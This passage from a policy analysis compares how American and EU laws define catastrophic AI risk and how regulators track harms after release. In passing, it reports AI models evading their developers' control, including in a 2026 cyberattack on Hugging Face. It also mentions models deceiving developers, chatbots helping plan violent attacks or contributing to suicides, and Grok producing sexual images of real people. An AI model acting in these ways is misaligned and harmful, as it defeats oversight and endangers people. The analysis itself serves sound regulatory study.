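The bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harm from other software to which the model did not materially contribute, and harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

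SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI's abilities develop.

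The demand for evidence fits Brundage and Ball's proposal fairly well, but the objection about settings counts against the proposal, because a developer can't tell from a model whether a hospital or a games company will use it.

### California's definition

Exactly a year later, California enacted Senate Bill 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

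- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is large enough, which means that it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property damage or losses above $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, it evades the control of its developer or user, or it acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In the last case its conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

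The act excludes three kinds of risk even if they meet these conditions. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a broadly trained model with many uses). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

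Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the conditions on both the size of the harm and the model's conduct. If a developer expects that its model might escape its control but cause $10 million in damage at worst, that is not a catastrophic risk under the act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the conditions in a single list, as though any one were enough.

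The single-incident condition became stricter while the bill was before the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, in which harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". The final act halved that threshold but kept only the single incident. Suppose a model works unsupervised for a criminal gang and steals $30 million from each of 40 banks over six months, for a total of $1.2 billion. The draft would probably have treated the thefts as one scheme, but under the act a developer could argue that they are 40 incidents, each far below the damage threshold.

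California also removed the words "dangerous capability" from the definition. In both bills, then, the focus shifted from a model's abilities to its conduct and the resulting harm.

SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unlike SB 1047, the act has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

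The definition includes development and internal use, so it could apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face was carried out by models that had evaded their developer's control, so it matches the act's list of causes, but there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that this version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model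 bill to the governor's desk*.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, and negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

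The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its numerical thresholds, single-incident condition, three causes and three exclusions. The act no longer bans release. It sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

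Neither California nor New York counts a fall in share value as property damage. If an attack destroys $700 million of a utility's equipment and the utility's shares lose $5 billion in value, the damage under either law is $700 million, which is below the threshold.

Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The engrossed bill, which predates the signed act, also uses California's definition (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Some duties begin in January 2027, and those on safety frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers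 will offer the same models across the country.

### A federal version

Congress may adopt much the same definition. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill keeps California's numbers and the single-incident condition and, like the California and New York laws, excludes falls in share value. The important change is that it adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the causes, alongside help with CBRN weapons. The help no longer has to be expert-level, but it counts only if it is not publicly available.

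That last condition could bring back the problem of a baseline that rises with each model. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain weapon, the same explanation from a newer model is arguably "publicly available" help, and the newer model poses no catastrophic risk on that basis. California avoids this by comparing a model's information only with sources other than foundation models. The federal bill also contains California's exclusion. That exclusion would be partly redundant if help from an older model already counted as publicly available.

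According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), section 9(b) of the bill would also stop states from creating further substantive duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by 29 November.

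The three state laws still stand. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may still move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The definitions differ mainly on these points:

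| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | More than $1 billion in property | More than $1 billion in property |
| Single incident required | No | Yes | Yes |
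| Cyberattacks that humans direct | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure | No | Yes, if the model helps with a "cyber weapon" |
| Other harms of similar size | Yes, to public safety and security | No | No |

### Four cases

Suppose a developer can foresee each of the following harms. Whether it counts under a law depends on some details, but the most likely results are these:

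| Law | AI-aided attack on a power grid, $2 billion in damage | Biased screening of a million job applicants | 60 deaths in a year, each linked to a separate chatbot conversation | Mass production of sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, as cyber offence | Disputed | Possibly, as a risk to public health | Possibly, as a risk to fundamental rights |
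| SB 1047 | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Only if the model acts without human oversight or evades control | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | No | No | No |

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to find a flaw in the power grid's control software and write code to exploit it. A member of the group then launches and steers the attack, which causes $2 billion in damage. SB 1047 would have covered this if the model gave precise enough instructions. The state laws don't, because a human supervised the attack, the model didn't evade anyone's control, and the attack didn't use a CBRN weapon. If the group had let the model carry out the whole attack by itself, the state laws would probably cover it.

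The state laws also count only damage to or loss of property, while a blackout does much of its harm by stopping work. If $1.5 billion of the total is lost sales, a developer could argue that only the other $500 million counts. The FRONTIER Act raises the same question, and also depends on whether the group's code is a "cyber weapon", a term missing from the bill's list of definitions. In the EU, the attack falls under one of the Code's four risks regardless of who directed it or how much damage it does.

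Suppose the model wrongly rejects 60,000 of the million job applicants, and each loses $20,000 in wages, or $1.2 billion in total. None of the American definitions covers this loss, although it exceeds their thresholds. Wages from a job that somebody never got are hardly property damage, the 60,000 decisions are not a single incident, and discrimination is not among the listed causes. SB 1047's last category would not have covered it either, because it concerned public safety and security. Whether the EU definition covers it depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is disputed.

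The 60 chatbot deaths exceed the state laws' threshold of 50, but the laws count deaths per incident, and each of these deaths is a separate incident. Even 6,000 such deaths would not meet the threshold. The laws also limit which causes count. A chatbot that encourages a suicide acts without supervision, but if a human did the same, the crime would usually not be murder or assault.

SB 1047 might have covered these deaths, since it didn't require them to result from a single incident and it listed more crimes. Someone would still have had to decide whether 60 separate deaths are "mass casualties". In the EU, a company could identify the deaths as a risk to public health, but would still have to decide whether that risk is specific to the most capable models. Under any of these laws, someone would also have to show that the conversations contributed to the deaths.

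Sexual images cause no deaths directly and little loss of property, so even the millions that Grok produced would not meet the American definitions. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. The EU has likewise dealt with them mainly through a separate ban.

### How these limits differ from a measurability test

The American definitions and Brundage and Ball's proposal would both leave out most of these harms, which makes them look more alike than they are. They share a concern with very large damage, although Brundage and Ball wanted their example of $10 billion to apply only to additions to the list. The exclusion for public information also works like a test of marginal risk. But none of the American definitions contains anything like the tests of observability and formal evaluation, and the results differ for several risks:

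| Risk | Can a developer measure it before release? | Does California's definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help for human hackers | Yes, fairly well | No, as long as humans direct the attack |
| Bias in hiring | Yes, but not how many employers will use the model | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Only if it leads to one of the three causes |
| Persuasion | Only its effects on individuals | No |
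| Help with a nuclear weapon | Hardly, outside classified settings | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
| A model that evades control | Its ability yes, its tendency partly | Yes, if the harm is large enough |

Investigators can easily apply a threshold of 50 people after an incident by counting the victims, but before release a developer can only estimate whether an attack would injure 40 people or 400. A developer can measure a model's abilities before release, for example by establishing that it solves half of a set of hacking challenges, but that result doesn't determine how much damage anyone will do with the model.

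The state laws partly make up for this through the duties they attach to the definition. A large developer must describe in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so in practice it will run many of the tests that Brundage and Ball had in mind. But if it has no good test for whether its model would evade control, the law still covers that risk, and the developer must still explain its approach to it. California doesn't require these thresholds to be measurable, whereas the EU's Code does for its four risks.

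The FRONTIER Act would rely even more on forecasts. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of both.

### Approaches outside the United States and the EU

Companies had agreed to a looser category of risk before any of these laws passed. In May 2024, at the Seoul AI summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. The commitments did not define a severe risk by deaths, damage or cause, so each company had to decide for itself what counted as severe. This is largely why company frameworks differ so much.

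South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI mainly by its use. The category covers systems in listed fields, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending, that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The biased screening product would count as high-impact even if it rejected only a few people. The act sets separate safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computation.

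China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take measures against discrimination. Providers must also undergo a security assessment if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so influence on the public can trigger a duty by itself. The British government's 2023 white paper left AI risks to existing regulators and proposed no statutory category like California's.

### The case for narrow statutes

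A developer can work with California's definition without settling what "society as a whole" means. It knows which kinds of conduct to look for and roughly how large the harm must be, and it can use one assessment in three states. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that states might otherwise adopt conflicting definitions (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

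However, the numbers make the definition look more precise than it is. Developers may disagree about when help becomes "expert-level" or oversight becomes "meaningful", and whether the attack on the power grid counts depends on whether oversight was meaningful.

Laws with narrow definitions also seem easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, whose last category of harm was open-ended, and a year later California had a law without such a category. Hochul insisted on moving New York's bill towards California's, and the federal bill has sponsors from both parties. But both states also dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and developers probably objected to that ban more than to the exact list of harms.

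Supporters of a narrow category can still regard bias and abuse images as important, because other laws can deal with them. In his veto message, Newsom pointed out that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that states are considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Such bills can apply to the company that uses a model as well as to its developer.

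At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued that states should keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

This argument depends on the other laws, which can change. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI act with duties for companies that use AI in high-risk decisions. In May 2026 it replaced the act with one based mainly on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said that this removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would at least leave room for such laws, because it preserves general laws, rules for companies that use AI and protections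 for minors.

### The case against them

Slow or scattered harm never reaches the threshold, however large its total. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of causing an incident that kills 1,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year, while another contributes to 60 separate deaths every year. Only the first can count as a catastrophic risk, and only if the incident has one of the listed causes, even though the second contributes to six times as many expected deaths.

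Treating them differently is reasonably defensible. If the deaths happen separately, the developer can change the model after the first few and perhaps prevent the rest, but after a single incident with 1,000 deaths it is too late. A disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, while the same number of deaths spread over years does not. But this defence assumes that somebody notices the first few deaths and connects them with the model.

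The state laws do little to make that happen. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot normally falls outside this definition. California's emergency services office could therefore receive every report SB 53 requires without learning of the 60 deaths.

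The computation threshold narrows the laws' coverage further. If a developer finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, none of these laws covers it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it may then need to pass further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement will stay the same unless the legislature revisits them.

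## How can a rule take in harms that appear only after release?

California's thresholds will stay the same until its legislature changes them, whatever models turn out to do. Tests before release have a similar weakness, because they cover only the harms that somebody anticipated. Regulators of medicines, banks and online platforms have faced this problem for longer, and they all act on information that emerges once a product is in use.

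### Medicines, banks and platforms

Before a regulator approves a medicine, it usually has trial results from a few thousand patients. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure. If the true rate of liver failure is p, the chance of seeing no cases is

(1 − p)^3,000 ≈ e^(−3,000p)

The chance of seeing no liver failure among 3,000 patients falls to 5% when the true rate is about 1 in 1,000, so that rate is the 95% upper limit after a clean trial. A developer gets the same limit from 3,000 clean test conversations. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because when no cases are seen the limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients. If two million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could suffer liver failure despite the clean trial.

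Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year, reports had linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants to look for the same problem. They were testing for a harm that had been discovered only after an earlier product's release, much as OpenAI added emotional reliance to its tests after finding problems in ChatGPT.

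Harms that appear after release are easier to trace to a medicine than to a chatbot. A doctor who treats an infant with a bowel obstruction will probably ask about recent vaccines, but nobody routinely asks people who have stopped seeing their friends which chatbot they use.

Since the 2008 financial crisis, banking regulators have ranked the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives equal weight to a bank's size, its links with other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. A bank's score is roughly its share of the total for the world's largest banks, averaged across these five categories and expressed in hundredths of a percent. A bank with an average share of 2% scores 200, which is above the cut-off of 130, so it must hold extra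 capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with an average share of 4.5% must hold extra capital worth 2.5% of those assets.

These scores measure a bank's place in the financial system and reveal little about how carefully it lends. Similar indicators would suit a case where 1,000 hospitals depend on one model, since no test of the model can reveal that dependence. The comparison is weaker for remedies, because extra capital absorbs losses whatever their cause and AI has no equally general buffer. A regulator who learns that a model has 50 million users knows that its faults matter but still has to find them.

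The Digital Services Act (DSA) combines a size threshold with a duty to look for harm. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four broad categories of risk every year: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and a group that includes public health, minors and mental well-being. Outside auditors check their work.

The first assessments, published in late 2024, suggest that a broad list of risks doesn't guarantee a careful search for them. Platforms chose their own methods, so the results are hard to compare. The analysis that CDT cited found that platforms paid less attention to the design of their own services. X left Grok out of its reports, but the categories were broad enough that the Commission could investigate the company without first extending the list.

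### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied these rules to ChatGPT, the first chatbot to face them (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), about three and a half times the threshold, so ChatGPT had probably passed it well before the Commission acted. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) reports that in March the Commission was still evaluating whether to designate ChatGPT.

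OpenAI must now assess risks including those to users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections, whether or not they are specific to the most advanced models. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface expected the designation to widen the company's duties beyond those in the AI Act, according to Axadle's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot Subject to Tougher EU Rules*. The first assessment is still to come. PPC Land gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027.

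The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is uncertain how much the designation covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that the rules should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. The alternative, classing ChatGPT as a platform, might have given OpenAI the liability protection that platforms have for their users' posts, even though ChatGPT writes its answers itself.

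Emotional dependence develops in conversation, so it may fall in the part of ChatGPT that the designation leaves out. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

### How new evidence reaches a company's list of risks

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, a company collects information on a model's abilities, propensities and effects for as long as the model is on the market. Samwald and colleagues suggest eleven methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, regular talks with affected groups, and privacy-protecting analysis of what people ask and what the model answers. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model,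 including a version with the fewest safeguards, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

Data on actual use can inform several steps of a risk assessment, according to the AI Office's account of its July 2026 meeting with signatories, as reported in Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The Office's first formal requests for information also covered monitoring. Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

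However, Measure 3.5 applies only to risks that a company has already identified as systemic. If a company has ruled out emotional dependence, the measure doesn't require the company to monitor for it, so the company may never collect the evidence that would change its mind.

The duty to report serious incidents, in Commitment 9, is broader. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the moment the company learns of its model's involvement:

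| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

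The harm doesn't have to come from one of the four specified risks, and the company doesn't need proof that its model caused it. Suppose a man kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, and the company has good reason to suspect that its model contributed. The company should report the death to the AI Office within 10 days, but normally wouldn't report it to California's emergency services office.

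The company must actively search sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers about any channels for reporting. In its own reports, it must eventually explain the root cause and describe any connected pattern that monitoring revealed, such as a series of near misses.

Incident reports still depend on somebody noticing the incident. If a biased model ranks a job applicant 40th instead of 12th, neither the applicant nor the model's developer ever learns of it. The AI Office will learn of harm spread thinly over many people mainly when researchers or journalists compare a large number of cases.

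### When a company must assess its model again

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for considering the risks acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- The model's abilities or propensities change, for instance through further training or new tools.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products.
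- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Better methods of testing appear, or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Because the third example includes similar models, an accident with one company's model can oblige its competitors to look again at theirs.

Such an update requires the company to repeat the full assessment, although it can keep the parts of the earlier one that are still sound. When it searches for risks at the start, it must consider what it has learned from monitoring and incidents, so it can add a harm that nobody foresaw to its list of risks. If the company then judges the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and assess the risk again before it proceeds.

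The procedure is weakest when a model stays the same but people start using it differently. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but a model is exempt if its abilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed. Suppose such a model has two million users who talk to it for ten minutes a day. A year later it has 30 million, and many of them talk to it for three hours a day. The routine update doesn't apply, so the company has to notice the change itself and accept that it undermines the earlier assessment. Even then, the Code requires a new assessment only within "a reasonable amount of time".

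New evidence also can't change the definition of systemic risk. Suppose the company with the biased hiring model decided before release that the bias was not a systemic risk, and a newspaper then shows that thousands of people with foreign names missed out on interviews because of the model. The company must report any breach of EU fundamental-rights law and consider the case in its next assessment. The article is strong evidence that the harm is large and has spread through many products. But if older models are just as biased, the company can still argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list of systemic risks again.

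### What signatories have assessed beyond the four

There is little public evidence on whether companies have added risks to the Code's four. The AI Office receives the full reports, but the public gets at most a summary, which the Code requires only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published an assessment that treats a fifth risk as systemic under the Code.

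OpenAI has published more than most companies. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its work on safety, security and transparency follows the Code. OpenAI put manipulation back on its list because the Code names it, so the compulsory list seems to strongly influence what companies assess. They may not volunteer to assess many risks that the Code leaves to their judgement.

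Companies test for other harms, as OpenAI does for emotional reliance. But they can run these tests as ordinary product safety work, without the outside evaluators and limits on release that the Code calls for when a risk is systemic.

Companies may have considered further risks and rejected them in reports that nobody outside the AI Office has seen, or they may hardly have looked for any. The AI Office can find out which, because each report must describe how the company searched for risks.

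The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a programme on social harms such as dependence or discrimination, but it has new ways to hear about them. The Brussels Times lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report suspected violations by its provider. A firm that sells a hiring product could use this channel if it found bias that the model's developer refused to investigate, although it would have to argue that the refusal breaks the Act. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's enforcement work.

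### Two triggers for classifying a model

Several proposals would base the rules on more than a model's most advanced abilities. Vanschoren, in his study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests placing a model in the systemic-risk class if it scores high on tests of general ability or poorly on safety benchmarks, which measure harmful tendencies directly. A model well behind the frontier could then enter the class because it readily helps with cyberattacks or gives strongly biased answers.

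Vanschoren would keep the cost down by testing in stages. Every general-purpose model would go through a fairly cheap screening of its abilities, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. Only models that scored high enough on ability, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would need the expensive safety tests. If the screening cost €20,000 per model and the full tests cost €500,000, fully testing 100 models would cost €50 million. Screening all 100 and fully testing only 15 would cost €9.5 million.

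Setting the threshold for a poor safety score would be difficult. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard. If the regulator set the limit at 10%, many ordinary models would count as posing systemic risk, and the class would no longer focus on a few providers. With a limit of 40%, the trigger might catch almost no models.

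The safety trigger also depends on existing tests, so it would help with bias but would have missed emotional reliance before anyone built a test for it. Vanschoren accepts that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms, and recommends adding adversarial testing by experts and continuous monitoring.

### Counting a model's users

In a companion study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine reach, which no test of a model can measure. They are concerned mainly with biases in ordinary use. A model that slightly favours one political position, or presents American customs as normal, has a small effect on each user, but the effects could add up across millions of people. Röttger and colleagues think these harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.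 But they think the harms are almost certainly happening already.

One proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, measured by counting users who send it more than a set number of requests in a month. Companies that offer models to the public or to their own staff, including those that host somebody else's model, would report these figures every month. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and compare the total with a threshold, probably in the millions. Surveys wouldn't work well because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Downloads and press mentions are also poor measures of use.

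The count would inevitably be rough. A company that buys access to a model through a programming interface may appear as one user while serving a million customers. Röttger and colleagues would have that company report its own users, even though this would count some people twice.

Their definition has a more serious drawback for the hiring case. It leaves out people who are merely subject to a model's decisions, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count. If 3,000 recruiters use a screening product to rank a million applicants, the model's reach is 3,000, and the applicants, who are most likely to suffer from the bias, aren't counted.

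Counting each version's users separately could also hide a large audience. Suppose the threshold is 10 million users, and a company spreads 24 million users evenly over three versions of a model. Each version has 8 million, so none reaches the threshold, even if all three have the same bias. The regulator would need a rule for adding up the users of versions that behave alike.

Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of companies would have to report their figures, though most of these companies probably collect them already. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Designation by reach would bring weaker models into the class and require the regulator to employ experts on social effects as well as on weapons and hacking. Such designation would also achieve little on its own if the drafters' reading of the Act is right.

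### Revising the compulsory list

Regulators could also keep a short compulsory list and change it as evidence arrives. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already contained recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the Code. In a July 2025 statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter, the drafters proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies know when to expect changes. They would also allow emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply.

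If reviews happen every two years and a harm comes to light at a random moment, the next review begins a year later on average. Drafting the first version took about nine months, although the drafters think later reviews could be less thorough. Such a delay may be acceptable for a bias that has existed for decades, but it is far too slow for harms like Grok's sexualised images, most of which appeared within days.

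An emergency update would be faster, but it would need a clear test for what counts as an emergency. Otherwise the AI Office might come under pressure to issue one after every scandal. The Code also requires measurable tiers for every risk on the compulsory list. If the Office added emotional dependence by emergency update, companies would immediately have to define levels of a harm that researchers are only beginning to measure.

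One solution would be to add a new risk in two steps. Companies would first have to monitor for it and share what they find, and a later review would decide whether they must also set tiers and hold back models that exceed them. The first step would be fairly cheap for many companies and would produce the evidence needed for the second. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the addition could reject the new version and try to show compliance with the Act another way.

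As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have begun the review of the Code that is due by 2027.

### Research by outsiders

Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to do more of this work, and outsiders can already learn a good deal without special access. According to Kaun, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in early 2026 that eight out of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan a violent attack. Most also failed to connect a series of requests that together clearly pointed to violence. But such a test doesn't show how many teenagers make these requests, which only the companies know.

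Studies of slow harms need many more participants. Suppose 2% of adults become seriously isolated in a given year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 14,000 heavy users and 14,000 similar people who don't use the chatbot. Among ten million heavy users, that difference would mean 50,000 more isolated people a year. The researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the difference arose because lonely people use chatbots more.

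Developers could jointly fund such a study and let outsiders direct it, but they would have to help find participants and, with their consent, supply data on how they use the model. The study would probably take years, and the model used at the start may no longer be available by the end. The findings would still help developers design tests for its successors.

Under Measure 7.6, a study that shows a company's assessment to be materially inaccurate could be a reason to repeat the assessment, although research alone doesn't oblige anyone to act. The AI Office could give such studies more effect by asking companies how they have responded to particular studies.

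### Is it fair for duties to change after release?

Brundage and Ball object that a model might gain or lose a systemic risk after release. This is a much stronger argument against changing a model's legal class than against a duty to monitor the model and correct what goes wrong.

If a model is classified as having systemic risk because it has become popular, its developer takes on a set of duties all at once. Some, such as adversarial testing, involve work the developer should have done before release. The developer may also have chosen a cheaper design because it didn't expect these duties.

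A duty to monitor and correct is the same on the day of release as it is two years later. The developer knows from the start that it must look for faults and respond to them, even though it doesn't know what they will be. Similarly, car makers know that they must recall dangerous cars but not which part will fail. The duty still applies to a company whose first year went well, so no one has to work out whether the company had good safeguards or good luck.

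It is also reasonable for duties to grow somewhat with a model's reach, since the same rate of dangerous advice harms far more people when a model is popular. Even if two equally capable models get the same test results, a regulator has reason to require more monitoring of the more popular one.

When a change of class is necessary, legislators can make it more predictable. The DSA gives a newly designated service four months to comply, and the designation ends only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. Without the one-year rule, a service with 44, 46 and 44 million users in successive months would enter and leave the class within a quarter. Banks have more than a year after their ranking is published before they must hold the extra capital. Röttger and colleagues likewise suggest that a company keep reporting its figures until it can show it no longer meets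 the threshold.

Measure 7.2 of the Code also requires a company to state before release the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. The company with the hiring model could write that it will reassess the bias if more than 5,000 employers use products built on the model, or if the gap in scores between applicants with foreign and local names exceeds two points in actual use. It would then know in advance what would lead to a new assessment. Because the company chooses the conditions itself, the AI Office would have to check that it hadn't set them so high that they would never be met.

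Some unpredictability remains, because no company can budget precisely for a fault that nobody has found. Regulators can limit this unpredictability by penalising companies for failing to monitor or to act on what they find, but not for failing to predict a harm that no reasonable developer would have foreseen.

Brundage and Ball's objection is strongest for open models. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't see how people use the copies, and hosting firms it has no contract with could spread the model widely enough to cross a threshold for reach. The developer can warn users and correct the next version, but it can't correct copies already downloaded. For these models, a rule has to rely much more on tests before release.
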